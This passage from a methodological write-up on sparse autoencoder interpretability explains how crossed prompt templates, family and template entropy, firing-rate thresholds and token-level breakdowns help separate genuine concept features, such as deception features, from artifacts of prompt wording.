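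A prompt set for deception might have six families of four templates each, and twenty facts that fit every template. Writing a deceptive and an honest version of each combination gives 960 prompts. If the researcher holds back one whole family and one template from each of the other five, 15 templates with 600 prompts remain for selecting features. The sample size for testing whether a feature depends on its template is closer to 15 than to 600, because all the prompts from one template share its fixed wording.

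### Keeping features that fire on every prompt

Templeton and colleagues noticed that the most active features on a single prompt often concern its syntax, punctuation or specific words. So they searched with sets of prompts and kept only the features that were active on every prompt in a set. They often added negative prompts and dropped any feature that fired on those. They found this filtering very useful for identifying features quickly.

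The results of such a filter depend entirely on the prompts in the two sets. The filter rejects a feature for the phrase "hide from" if any deceptive prompt lacks the phrase. If every deceptive prompt contains it, the filter can reject the feature only if at least one negative prompt contains it too. Adding a sentence about how deer hide from wolves to the negative set would therefore help more than adding a hundred honest prompts without the phrase.

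The filter also discards real concept features, and more of them as the prompt set grows. A feature that fires on 95% of the prompts that express its concept, independently from prompt to prompt, has a 77% chance of firing on all of five prompts but only a 36% chance of firing on all of twenty. Templeton and colleagues mostly used a handful of prompts, so they may have lost few concept features this way. A narrow concept feature will probably fail the filter even with five prompts if they are as varied as they should be.

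Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use a less strict version in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They wanted features that help Gemma-2-2B carry out instructions given in the prompt, such as copying a word that followed an earlier sequence or applying a made-up rule. For each of four tasks, they built 1,000 families of 50 prompts. The prompts in a family shared a template, a set of demonstrations or a mapping. They kept a feature if it fired on at least 90% of all prompts, and on at least 90% of the prompts in at least 90% of the families. This left between 4 and 78 of about 65,000 features, depending on the task and the SAE.

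These thresholds remove features that respond to the wording of a few families, but they can't remove a feature that responds to something every family of a task shares. For example, all the prompts in the rule task follow a question-and-answer layout and end with "A:", and Hoang and colleagues recorded the features at the last token. A feature that responds to that ending would pass the thresholds. Control prompts with the same ending but no rule to apply would have exposed it, but the selection included none.

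Hoang and colleagues have some evidence against a purely format-based explanation. In one SAE, four of the five features selected for copying were also among the nine selected for labelling groups of words, a task with a different format. Removing those nine features lowered accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing equally active random features left it at 93.6% on average. The features clearly matter for the task, but a model may also need to recognise a prompt's layout to answer it, so a large effect does not prove that a feature represents the operation itself. Hoang and colleagues suggest that the features specific to one task may reflect its structure or formatting.

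### Changing one part of a template at a time

Two templates meant to differ in one respect often differ in others. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found such a case in SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in when a user objects. The study measures behaviour and doesn't involve SAEs, but the problem is the same. The SycEval paper had reported that models give in more often when the objection comes before their answer than when it comes after. But at the two weakest of the four levels of objection, only the early objection named an answer for the model to adopt.

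Gupta and colleagues added the missing prompt, a late objection that also names an answer. They could then vary whether the objection named an answer while keeping its timing fixed, and vary the timing while both objections named an answer. The table shows the effect of each change, in percentage points, on the share of replies that adopted the user's answer.

| Model | Task | Naming an answer | Objecting early instead of late |
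|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | free text | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | free text | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

With the original multiple-choice templates, early objections appeared to raise the share for Qwen2.5-3B by 31.4 points. That figure is the sum of a large naming effect and a smaller, opposite timing effect. A feature's contrastive score can combine two effects in the same way, so even its sign may be misleading.

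The timing column, which compares early and late objections, still includes some effect of phrasing, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as timing alone. In the multiple-choice version, the late objection includes "I think you are wrong are you sure?", while the early one asks why the named answer is the answer to the question. The naming results are more trustworthy because the multiple-choice prompts for that comparison differ by only one added sentence.

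The audit also shows that position matters. On the same 36 questions, moving an instruction about the answer format from the objection to the question raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B gave in by 19.0 points and lowered Qwen3-4B's rate by 7.8. Because the instruction's wording also changed slightly, Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in free text with identical wording. There, the move lowered the rate by 5.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B. To control for length in the multiple-choice tests, they included a filler sentence about having looked at the question again that evening. Its length was within one token of that of an instruction to be concise.

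Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) kept the content fixed and changed the output format in their study of SAE features, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* They used 60 patient descriptions, each in a structured and a conversational style, and asked three models how urgently the patient needed care. Each description appeared once with a request for free text and once with 50 to 60 extra tokens of instructions to answer with the letter of one of four options. The clinical text was byte-for-byte identical across the two output formats.

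In every model, three features chosen because they respond to medical text peaked inside the patient description at least 98.3% of the time. Random features of similar strength tended to peak on the multiple-choice instructions. At the last token before the model chose its letter, the medical features were inactive in all 60 cases. A researcher who looked only at that token would have missed them and found mostly features that peak on the format text. This is another reason to be cautious about the features that Hoang and colleagues selected at the last token.

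The study is weaker evidence that the medical features don't depend on format. The multiple-choice instructions came after the patient description, so they could not affect the activations on that description. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this. When they looked only at tokens in the shared description, medical and random features were equally stable. To test whether a format changes how a feature responds to content, a researcher has to place some of the template before the slot.

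All four combinations of style and format contained medical content, so the design can show whether a feature responds to the format, but not whether it represents medicine or some other property of the descriptions. Evidence that the features represent medicine depends on how Fraile Navarro and colleagues chose them. For two of the models, they compared the 60 free-text prompts with 30 non-medical prompts in a patient's voice, then tested the chosen features on the same 60 cases. They note that using a separate set of prompts for selection would have made the result stronger.

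A small experiment posted on a forum crosses content and template more fully. An independent researcher had found that abstract and concrete words activate largely separate SAE features in Gemma 3 270M, but each kind of word had its own template. Abstract words appeared in "A nuance of the debate over … is" and concrete words in "One of the components of … is". The researcher then put ten words of each kind, such as "censorship" and "limestone", into five sentence frames, making 100 prompts. One frame was the original pair of templates, and the other four, such as "Tell me about …", used the same wording for both kinds of word.

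The overlap between the two kinds of word (the number of features active for both divided by the number active for either) was 0.059 in the original frame and between 0.17 and 0.24 in the others. The original templates therefore enlarged a separation that already existed. Any two groups of ten words will activate somewhat different features, so the size of the remaining separation depends on the baseline. In an earlier experiment, the researcher measured overlaps of 0.28 to 0.29 for weaker contrasts, such as positive and negative words. If that is a fair baseline, the templates accounted for somewhat more of the original separation than the words did.

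Individual features varied more. Of the features that favoured concrete words in at least four frames, 33 of 57 did so in all five, compared with 4 of 18 for abstract words. Even a feature that favours the same kind of word in all five frames may not represent the concept. The researcher judged that about 30% of the robust features were coincidental, including one for the letter "m", which occurs in several of the concrete words. Removing such features would take more words, because changing the frames leaves the same twenty words in place.

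The researcher also tested about 280 Wikipedia sentences that contained the words, and all 75 robust features fired there as well. This test was easy to pass, because any value above zero counted and the researcher did not check whether the features still favoured the same kind of word.

### Empty cells and shared authors

Some concepts don't fit naturally into every template. Gupta and colleagues could not write an early objection that names no answer, because there is nothing else to object to before the model has replied, so their design has three cells instead of four. They can measure the effect of timing when both objections name an answer, but they can't tell whether timing would have the same effect if neither did.

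Negated prompts, such as "You must not hide from the user that the battery overheats", can fill some of the gaps. But a concealment feature may fire on this sentence because the sentence mentions concealment, even though it asks for honesty. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond both to instances of a concept and to discussions of it, so this is plausible. Someone who treats every response to the negated prompt as evidence of an artifact could therefore discard a real concept feature. Honest prompts that use the phrase in an unrelated sense, like the one about deer, avoid this problem but change the subject.

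Sometimes it is better to leave a cell empty than to fill it with a sentence nobody would write, since the odd phrasing could activate other features. A template with only a deceptive version doesn't allow a within-template comparison, but it can still show whether a feature fires on deception when the usual phrases are absent.

When one author writes all the templates, the prompts can share habits of wording even if they differ in setting and sentence structure. That author is increasingly likely to be a language model. Templeton and colleagues, for example, sometimes had Claude 3 models write varied prompts on a topic, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. A phrase that appears in every prompt does little harm in a crossed design, because the concept and control versions contain it equally. The harmful phrases are those that appear only with the concept. If the model puts "secretly"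 or "without raising suspicion" into every deceptive version, whatever the template, a feature for those words will look like a deception feature throughout the set. Testing on held-back templates by the same author will not reveal this, but checking which tokens the feature fires on may.

Asking the model for more templates would not solve the problem, because the earlier calculation about accidental cues does not apply when all the wordings reflect the same writing habits. It is better to use several authors, preferably both people and models from different developers. The researcher can then hold out everything one author wrote.

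## Measuring how concentrated a feature is across families and templates

A researcher can run the prompts through the SAE and record each candidate feature's average activation on each template. A hundred candidates and twenty templates give two thousand averages, too many to judge by eye. Entropy summarizes a feature's twenty averages in one or two numbers that measure how evenly its activation is spread across the templates.

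### Entropy over templates and families

Let $A_t$ be a feature's total activity on the prompts that use template $t$. Dividing it by the feature's activity in the whole set gives the template's share, $p_t = A_t/\sum_s A_s$. Template entropy is the Shannon entropy of these shares,

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

where a template with a share of zero contributes nothing. The unit is the bit. Suppose that someone draws a piece of the feature's activity at random, and a second person has to find out which template it came from by asking yes-or-no questions. With well-chosen questions, the second person needs about $H(T)$ of them on average. A feature that fires in only one template has an entropy of 0, since there is nothing to ask. A feature that is equally active in all $n$ templates has the highest possible entropy, $\log_2 n$. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (2022)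 uses the same two limits to tell whether one unit of a network or many units respond to a given part of the input.

Family entropy applies the formula to families. A family's share $p_f$ is the sum of its templates' shares, and

$$H(F) = -\sum_f p_f\log_2 p_f$$

If each template belongs to only one family, family entropy is a part of template entropy. To see this, write each template's share as $p_t = p_f\,p_{t|f}$, where $p_{t|f}$ is the template's share of the activity in its own family. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

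$$H(T) = -\sum_f\sum_{t\in f} p_f\,p_{t|f}\left(\log_2 p_f + \log_2 p_{t|f}\right)$$

Within a family, the values of $p_{t|f}$ add up to 1. The terms with $\log_2 p_f$ therefore add up to $H(F)$, and what remains is

$$H(T\mid F) = \sum_f p_f\left(-\sum_{t\in f}p_{t|f}\log_2 p_{t|f}\right)$$

This is the within-family template entropy. It is the average entropy over the wordings inside a family, and families in which the feature is more active count for more. The result is

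$$H(T) = H(F) + H(T\mid F)$$

$H(F)$ measures how widely the feature's activity is spread across tasks and scenarios, and $H(T\mid F)$ measures how widely it is spread across different wordings of the same task.

Subtracting $H(F)$ from $H(T)$ gives the wrong answer if families share templates. Suppose four families all use the same five sentence frames, and a feature fires on only one of them, equally in every family. Then $H(T)$ is 0 and $H(F)$ is 2 bits, so the difference is −2 bits, but entropy cannot be negative. Treating each combination of family and frame as a separate template avoids the problem.

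Family and template entropy apply Shannon entropy directly, but they are not an established screening method and have no agreed cut-off. Researchers have applied the same formula to other groupings, such as languages, image classes and the layers of a model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) applies it to the vocabulary items on which a feature fires. Most of the problems encountered in these applications also arise with templates.

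### Four families of five templates

For example, a prompt set about deception could have four families (a seller, a doctor, a job applicant and a card player) with five templates each. The maximum is then $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits for family entropy, $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits for template entropy and $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits for within-family template entropy.

| Where the feature is active | $H(F)$ | $H(T\mid F)$ | $H(T)$ | Effective number of templates |
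|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally in all 20 templates | 2 | 2.32 | 4.32 | 20 |
| 90% in one template, the rest equally in the other 19 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 1.9 |
| Equally in the five templates of one family | 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 5 |
| Equally in one template of each family | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The effective number of templates is $2^{H(T)}$, the number of equally active templates that would give the same entropy. It is often easier to understand than entropy in bits. Because the family and within-family entropies add, the effective numbers multiply. For example, a feature with 1.9 effective templates could have about 1.4 effective families with about 1.3 effective templates in each.

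For the feature with 90% of its activity in one template, the calculation is

$$H(T) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{19} = 0.14 + 0.76 = 0.89$$

after rounding. The small remainder contributes most of the entropy, because it is scattered over nineteen templates. A little background activity can therefore make a feature look less concentrated than it is.

This feature is the most suspicious of the four. Suppose its main template is "Make sure the customer never learns that". The other four seller templates are also requests for concealment, so a concealment feature should activate on them too. The suspicion would be wrong if those four templates expressed concealment too weakly, so a person should read them before dropping the feature.

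A feature that is equally active throughout one family looks more like a narrow concept feature. It responds to all five wordings but only in one scenario, as a feature for hiding defects from buyers would. But a feature for the word "customer" would show the same pattern if all five seller templates contained it. The pattern is good evidence for a concept only if the templates in the family share little wording.

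The feature that fires in one template of each family has the highest possible family entropy, so it would look broad if we measured families alone. However, its within-family entropy is 0. Most likely, it fires on a phrase, such as "hide from", that the author used once in every family. It could also represent direct orders to deceive, if each family has one template with such an order. Template entropy alone would hardly distinguish this feature (2 bits) from the one active throughout a single family (2.32 bits).

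A broad concept feature would ideally be equally active across all families and templates, but so could a feature for question marks or one that fires on honest and deceptive prompts alike. The entropies must be computed from the concept prompts, and they supplement the comparison with control prompts rather than replace it. The two can't be combined by computing the entropy of the difference between concept and control activity in each template, because some differences will be negative and the formula needs shares that are zero or more.

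### Languages and scripts

The nearest published relative of template entropy measures how a feature's activity falls across languages. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted a measure that Tang and colleagues had devised for single neurons. For each of 15 languages, they computed $r_k$, the share of tokens in language $k$ on which the feature fires. They then divided the rates by their sum and took the entropy of the result:

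$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k\ln p_k,\qquad p_k = \frac{r_k}{\sum_j r_j}$$

Their final selection compares the rates directly, with no entropy cut-off. A feature must fire on more than 10% of the tokens and at least 98% of the examples in some language, and its rate in every other language must be less than half its highest rate. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million features met these conditions.

When there are many groups, a rule that compares the largest value with the second largest can pass a feature whose entropy is close to the maximum. For example, a feature that fires on 40% of the tokens in one language and just under 20% in each of the other 14 would pass the rule about half the highest rate, although its entropy is 3.88 bits out of a possible 3.91. The actual features were probably much more concentrated, since suppressing them made the model worse at predicting text in their own language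 and had relatively little effect on other languages.

Andrylie and colleagues regard the selected features as language-specific. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such features depend on the language or its writing system. The researchers converted sentences in languages such as Hindi and Chinese to Latin script, keeping the words and their order unchanged, and repeated the selection. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the features selected for the two scripts was typically below 0.3, where 1 would mean identical lists. Overlap with the English features was close to zero. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the selection much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, the overlap between the original and shuffled text was often above 0.7.

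Many features with low entropy over languages therefore seem to follow the script. The original corpora could not have revealed this, because each language appeared only in its usual script, just as the deceptive prompts in the earlier example appeared only in one template. Repeating the selection also changes the list somewhat, because some features fall just short of a threshold the second time. This is unlikely to be the main cause, since Spanish, which already uses the Latin alphabet, kept a higher overlap than the other languages. A bigger concern is that machine-romanised Chinese is unusual text, which the model may not process as Chinese to the same extent. But Verma and colleagues report the same separation in larger models that understand romanised text better.

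High entropy needs interpretation too. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) computed entropy over image classes for the SAE features of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Among the features they could interpret, low-entropy ones tended to represent a particular class, while high-entropy ones represented a style shared by images of many classes. Many high-entropy features that fired rarely and weakly had no recognisable meaning.

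A prompt's fixed wording is like an image's style, and the content of its slot is like the image's class. A template artifact should therefore have low entropy over templates and high entropy over the facts in the slots. A feature that has high entropy over templates but fires on only one of the twenty facts probably responds to a word in that fact, such as "battery".

### Firings, summed values and top examples

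The formula does not specify what counts as activity. Counting firings gives a value of 0.1 the same weight as a value of 50. Summing the values gives strong responses more weight, but a single template can then dominate the result. Suppose a feature fires once per prompt in all twenty templates, with a value of 50 in one of them and 1 in the rest. Its template entropy is 4.32 bits when counting firings and 2.02 bits when summing values. Neither figure is wrong, because the weak firings could be noise, or the concept could be present in every template and unusually clear in one.

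Both methods also depend on how many tokens in a prompt activate the feature. A feature for deception might fire on every word of a long deceptive sentence but on only one word of a short one. Averaging each prompt's peak activation within a template avoids this, and matches how Ma and colleagues rank features. Peaks still tend to rise with prompt length, so the templates should be similar in length. It seems sensible to calculate entropy mainly from the average peaks, and also from the share of prompts on which the feature fires. If the two entropies differ widely, the feature's values in each template are worth checking.

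Using only the top examples is riskier for a template screen because it can make a slight preference look like an artifact. Lim and colleagues calculated their entropies from the images that activated each feature most strongly, which suits their purpose of describing what a feature responds to best. But suppose a feature's peak is always 10 in one template and 9 in the other nineteen, and each template has twenty prompts. The top twenty examples then all come from one template, so their template entropy is 0 bits, while the entropy calculated from each template's average peak is 4.32 bits.

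### Unequal templates and unequal prompt sets

If one of twenty templates has ten times as many prompts as each of the others, summing the activity of a feature that responds equally to every template gives a template entropy of only 3.71 bits. Averaging the activity per prompt gives 4.32 bits, the maximum for twenty templates. Andrylie and colleagues needed this kind of correction because their corpora ranged from about 40,000 to 120,000 tokens per language. However, averages for small templates are noisy, and one firing in five prompts counts as much as forty firings in two hundred.

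The concept may also occur more often in some templates than in others, especially if the prompts only tempt a model to lie or come from real conversations. Suppose the concept occurs in 80% of the prompts of one template and 20% of those of another. A perfect concept feature has an entropy of 0.72 bits over the two templates, not the maximum of 1 bit, although the wording has no influence on it. If reliable labels exist, averaging over only the prompts that contain the concept solves this. Otherwise, the researcher can estimate the share $q_t$ of the concept's occurrences that fall in each template and compute

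$$D = \sum_t p_t\log_2\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

which is 0 if the feature's activity follows the concept exactly and grows as the two diverge. When the concept occurs equally often in all $n$ templates, $D$ is simply $\log_2 n - H(T)$. A crossed design with the same number of concept prompts in every template makes the correction unnecessary.

Entropy can be divided by its maximum to compare prompt sets of different sizes. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) divides entropy over layers by $\ln n_L$, where $n_L$ is the number of layers, to compare models of different depth. For templates, the normalised form is $H(T)/\log_2 n$, which lies between 0 and 1. The maximum of $H(T\mid F)$ is $\sum_f p_f\log_2 n_f$, where $n_f$ is the number of templates in family $f$, so it depends on the feature if $n_f$ varies between families. For a feature that fires only in families with one template,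 this maximum is 0 and the normalised value is undefined. This is appropriate because such families contain no information about how the feature responds to a change of wording.

Normalised entropy is hard to compare across template sets of different sizes. A feature equally active in 2 of 4 templates scores 0.5, and so does one equally active in 10 of 100. The effective number of templates distinguishes them, so it is worth reporting as well.

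### Features that seldom fire

Ten firings can fall in at most ten templates, so their entropy cannot exceed $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, even in a set whose maximum is 4.32. It is usually lower, because some of the ten land in the same template by chance. For a feature that is equally likely to fire in any of the twenty templates in the four-family set, ten firings give the following averages:

| Entropy | Average with ten firings | Maximum | Average as share of maximum |
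|---|---|---|---|
| $H(F)$ | 1.75 | 2 | 88% |
| $H(T\mid F)$ | 1.15 | 2.32 | 50% |
| $H(T)$ | 2.91 | 4.32 | 67% |

The bias is worst for within-family entropy, the value that matters most for recognising an artifact. A rare feature with no preference for any wording will appear to have one. The bias shrinks quickly with more data. For $N$ firings and $n$ templates, template entropy falls short of its maximum by about $(n-1)/(2N\ln 2)$ bits once $N$ is well above $n$. With a hundred firings in twenty templates, the shortfall is about 0.14 bits.

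A feature can have low entropy over labels because it covers only one or two examples. *Demystifying Relational Latent Representations* (2017) tested this explanation for features learned from data about objects and their relations, many of which had low entropy. It plotted entropy against the number of examples covered and ruled the explanation out, because many low-entropy features covered about as many examples as the original features did. The same plot takes little work to make for SAE features and shows whether a screen is mostly removing rare ones.

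A shuffled-label baseline shows what entropy to expect from each feature by chance. The researcher keeps each prompt's activity fixed, randomly reassigns the template labels among prompts of the same family, and recomputes $H(T\mid F)$. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often chance alone produces an entropy as low as the observed one. For the feature with ten firings, 1.1 bits would be unremarkable, but 0 bits would be strong evidence that the feature fires more on certain wordings. For family entropy, the researcher shuffles the family labels across whole templates, so that prompts from the same template stay together.

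The shuffling has to move whole prompts, not individual tokens. If all ten firings come from one prompt, every shuffle gives an entropy of 0, so the observed 0 is not evidence of an artifact. Shuffling tokens independently would make the same feature look like a clear artifact. With enough prompts, even good concept features will differ significantly from the baseline, since some templates express the concept more strongly than others. The size of the drop in entropy below the baseline is therefore more informative than its statistical significance.

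Another precaution is to require a minimum number of firings. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) evaluates a feature only if it fires on at least 15 text samples drawn from two million tokens and still fires on at least 90% of those samples after they are shortened. Together, these conditions excluded an average of 35% of features in SAEs with 4,000 to 65,000 features. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, they excluded 51% at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of one million. These figures show how many features a minimum can remove, especially from large dictionaries, which are the most likely to contain narrow features, although the paper does not aim to find artifacts. A feature below the minimum should count as untested, because dropping it along with the artifacts would increase the number of concept features wrongly discarded. If the concept is narrow, the researcher can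 often write more prompts until the feature has fired enough.

### Firing rates and coverage

A screen can also measure how often a feature fires instead of how evenly it fires across families and templates. Hoang and colleagues' 90% rule sets minimum firing rates across all prompts and within families. They set no cut-off for family or template entropy.

Their definition of a family depends on the task. For copying, a family is a random sequence of words followed by a target word. For labelling, it is an assignment of labels to groups of trigger words, and for translation, it is a pair of languages with a few sample translations. Families within a task differ mainly in content, so entropy over them would miss a feature's dependence on the shared layout, as the 90% rule does.

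The 90% rule is far stricter than an entropy cut-off would normally be. Each task has 50,000 prompts, and Hoang and colleagues check one token in each, so a feature that passes has at least 45,000 firings. At most 50 of these can come from any one family, so no family's share exceeds $1/900$ and the entropy is at least $\log_2 900 = 9.81$ bits, or 98.5% of the maximum. A feature can have the maximum entropy and still fail the rule, for example if it fires on one prompt in every family, which is a firing rate of only 2%.

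A high firing rate is a reasonable requirement for a feature that supposedly takes part in every instance of a task, but narrow concept features will rarely meet it. An entropy criterion doesn't require a high firing rate, so it can keep a feature that fires on a small share of the prompts in every template. This is useful when the feature represents a rare variant of the concept, but the criterion can also keep features that fire at random.

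*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) measures stability under paraphrase with two numbers, the firing rate and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of a feature's values divided by their mean). Ten features selective for first names, such as Jane and Tom, fired on every paraphrase with little variation. The paper concludes that these features do not depend on a specific surface form. But a feature for the word "Jane" would also fire on every paraphrase that keeps the name, so the test can only rule out dependence on the rest of the sentence.

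The coefficient of variation is closely related to entropy. If $CV$ is its value across the average activities of $n$ templates, then

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t p_t^2} = \frac{n}{1+CV^2}$$

and the left side is another kind of effective number of templates. It gives less weight than entropy to small shares. For the feature with 90% of its activity in one template, it is 1.2 instead of 1.9. Hoang and colleagues use both versions for a different purpose, which is to count the directions in which removing a feature changes the model's output. They treat an entropy-based number more than 1.5 times as large as the other as a sign of a long tail of small components. The same comparison could pick out template artifacts with weak background activity elsewhere.

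A feature can be active in many families without having the same effect in all of them. Hoang and colleagues made 239 feature selections with the 90% rule across four tasks and three SAEs. Removing the selected feature changed the output in one consistent direction in only 3 cases. Most of the others had too little structure to classify or effects that varied widely with the prompt. We would expect this of a feature that helps copy a word, since copying "apple" and copying "car" require different outputs.

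### Comparing templates on the same questions

Entropy pools all the prompts of a template, so if the templates contain different content, a difference between them may come from that content. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, avoided this by comparing templates on the same questions. They were looking for SAE features that predict when the 1B and 4B Gemma 3 models answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, and wanted to exclude features that merely follow the format.

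They took questions from eight datasets and presented each in three templates, which differed in how they marked the options ("A.", "(A)" or "A:") and in the cue for the answer, such as "Final answer:". They also used four orders of the answer options. For each combination of question and order, they took the feature's peak values in the three templates and subtracted the average of the three. If $r_i$ is what remains for prompt $i$, $\bar r_c$ is its average in template $c$, and $n_c$ is the number of prompts in that template, the prompt score is

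$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,\bar r_c^{\,2}}{\sum_i r_i^2}$$

This is the share of the remaining variation that the template explains. A feature that responds more strongly to hard questions gets no penalty for it, because every question appears in all three templates.

The score behaves quite differently from entropy, however. Suppose a feature fires on a share $q$ of the questions, always with the same value, but only in one of the three templates. Its template entropy is 0 whatever $q$ is. Subtracting the averages leaves two thirds of the value in that template and minus one third in each of the others, for the questions on which it fires. The formula then gives

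$$\eta^2 = \frac{\tfrac{2}{3}q^2}{\tfrac{2}{3}q} = q$$

A complete template artifact that fires on 58% of the questions has an $\eta^2$ of 0.58, and an equally complete one that fires on 0.13% has an $\eta^2$ of 0.0013. The score can also be high when the template hardly matters. If a feature has values of 10, 10.1 and 10.2 in the three templates on every question, its $\eta^2$ is 1 because the template explains all of the small variation that remains, but its entropy is nearly maximal.

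Nourbakhsh and colleagues converted the raw score to a percentile among the features tested in the same setting, leaving out features that were active on fewer than 20 prompts. They did the same for three other scores, which measure how much a feature depends on the letter of the correct answer, the order of the options, and the topic or text. A feature's artifact risk is the highest of its four percentiles, and they excluded features with a risk above 0.80.

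Percentiles rank features without showing how serious the problem is. About a fifth of the features would exceed 0.80 on the prompt score even if templates had almost no influence on any of them. If the four scores were unrelated, 59% of the features would exceed 0.80 on at least one. Nourbakhsh and colleagues state that the risk is a relative score and not a probability of contamination. The score can help choose the cleanest candidates from a large pool, but it can't show how many template artifacts the pool contains.

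Excluding features selected from the text of the correct and the leading wrong answer, there were 81,304 candidates. The artifact gate and several other conditions, including activity on at least 100 prompts and evidence from at least two datasets, reduced these to 2,205. A ranking then reduced them to 300, whose average risk was 0.712, not far below the limit. Of the 55 that went on to further tests, 26 still carried a tag for a possible artifact or a semantic pattern.

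Nourbakhsh and colleagues also applied the gate to an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for detecting hallucinations with SAE features. Of the 711 features this version used, 679 exceeded the limit in every setting where it selected them, a much higher share than unrelated scores would produce. But these features were active on a median of 58% of the prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the features Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected at the same token position. The prompt score rises with how often a template-dependent feature fires, and percentiles preserve the order of the scores, so some of the difference may reflect density rather than template dependence. Reporting template entropy for both groups would help separate the two explanations.

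The features that passed the gate had modest effects when Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed their values at the question and the answer options. The gap between the model's scores for the correct answer and the leading wrong answer moved by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random active features. The changes corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for the random features. The direction of the effect was no more consistent across templates and answer orders than for the random features. The researchers did not run the same test on predictive features from their pool that had failed the gate, so the results cannot show whether screening out template dependence made any difference.

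## Checking which tokens a feature fires on

Family entropy and template entropy cannot distinguish a concept feature from a feature for a word that appears in every template. If every deceptive prompt in the four-family deception set contained "secretly" and no honest prompt did, a feature for that word would have a family entropy of 2 bits and a template entropy of 4.32 bits, the same as an ideal deception feature. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to check which tokens the feature fires on.

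### Sorting the firings

The researcher runs the concept prompts through the SAE and lists every position where the feature fires, along with the token, the feature's value and the few tokens before it. The researcher then sorts the positions into five groups: special tokens (such as the start-of-text token that many models place before a prompt, or the markers between chat turns), the first word of the prompt, other template words, slot content, and punctuation. A short script can do this, because the researcher knows where each slot begins and ends. The resulting breakdown is the feature's token composition.

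Template words usually make up most of a prompt, so even a feature that fired at random would fire mostly on them. Each group's share of the feature's firings therefore needs to be compared with its base rate, which is its share of all the tokens in the prompts.

Suppose there are 20 deceptive prompts per template, or 400 in total, each 25 tokens long. A candidate feature fires on 500 of the 10,000 tokens. "Secretly" has its own row here:

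| Kind of token | Number per prompt | Share of all tokens | Firings | Share of firings | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text token | 1 | 4% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| First word | 1 | 4% | 4 | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| "secretly" | 1 | 4% | 380 | 76% | 19 |
| Other template words | 12 | 48% | 32 | 6.4% | 0.13 |
| Slot content | 8 | 32% | 68 | 13.6% | 0.4 |
| Punctuation | 2 | 8% | 16 | 3.2% | 0.4 |

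The feature fires on "secretly" 19 times as often as chance would predict. If the table had counted "secretly" with the other template words, that group would have had 82% of the firings and 52% of the tokens, a ratio of only 1.6. It is therefore worth breaking each group into individual words before drawing conclusions.

It also helps to check how often the feature fires when the word appears. The feature fires on 95% of the occurrences of "secretly" (380 of 400) and on 1.25% of all other tokens (120 of 9,600). If it fired on only a tenth of the occurrences, it would be harder to explain as a feature for the word, since something else would have to determine which tenth.

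Token entropy summarises the same list in one number. Its formula is the same as for template entropy, except that each vocabulary item's share of the firings replaces each template's share of the activity.

If the other 120 firings fall evenly on 30 vocabulary items, the token entropy is

$$0.76\log_2\frac{1}{0.76} + 0.24\log_2 125 = 0.30 + 1.67 = 1.97\text{ bits}$$

which corresponds to about four equally common tokens. As with templates, scattered weak firings can raise the entropy considerably. If the feature's value is 8 on "secretly" and 0.5 everywhere else, weighting each firing by its value lowers the token entropy to 0.23 bits. It makes sense to compute both versions.

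Rare features are an even bigger problem for token entropy than for template entropy, because there are many more possible tokens than templates. A hundred firings can give at most 6.64 bits, even if the feature would fire on many more tokens in a larger sample. The prompts also limit token entropy, because they repeat the same few hundred words. A suitable baseline is the entropy of an equal number of tokens drawn at random from the same prompts. The researcher should also measure token entropy on general text, where the concept can occur in words that the prompts don't contain.

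The tokens a feature fires on may be only pieces of words. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined automatically labelled features of Llama 3.1 8B. One feature in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on "coffee", "espresso", and German and Japanese text about coffee. Another in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", fired on the piece "coff", including in "coffin". In a set of prompts about cafés, both would look like coffee features. A third feature, supposedly for Morocco, fired on the letters "mor" in other words. Ronge and colleagues picked these examples as warnings, so they don't show how common such features are, but they are a good reason to list the actual tokens and check which other words contain them.

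A feature may also be responding to text before the token it fires on. A feature for "hide from" may fire only on "from", and one that fires on a full stop may be responding to the whole sentence. In chat models, information about the entire request can accumulate at the special tokens just before the answer. So a feature that fires only on punctuation or special tokens isn't necessarily a formatting feature. A useful test is to compare its activations on the same token in the deceptive and honest versions of the same template.

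### What low and high token entropy can mean

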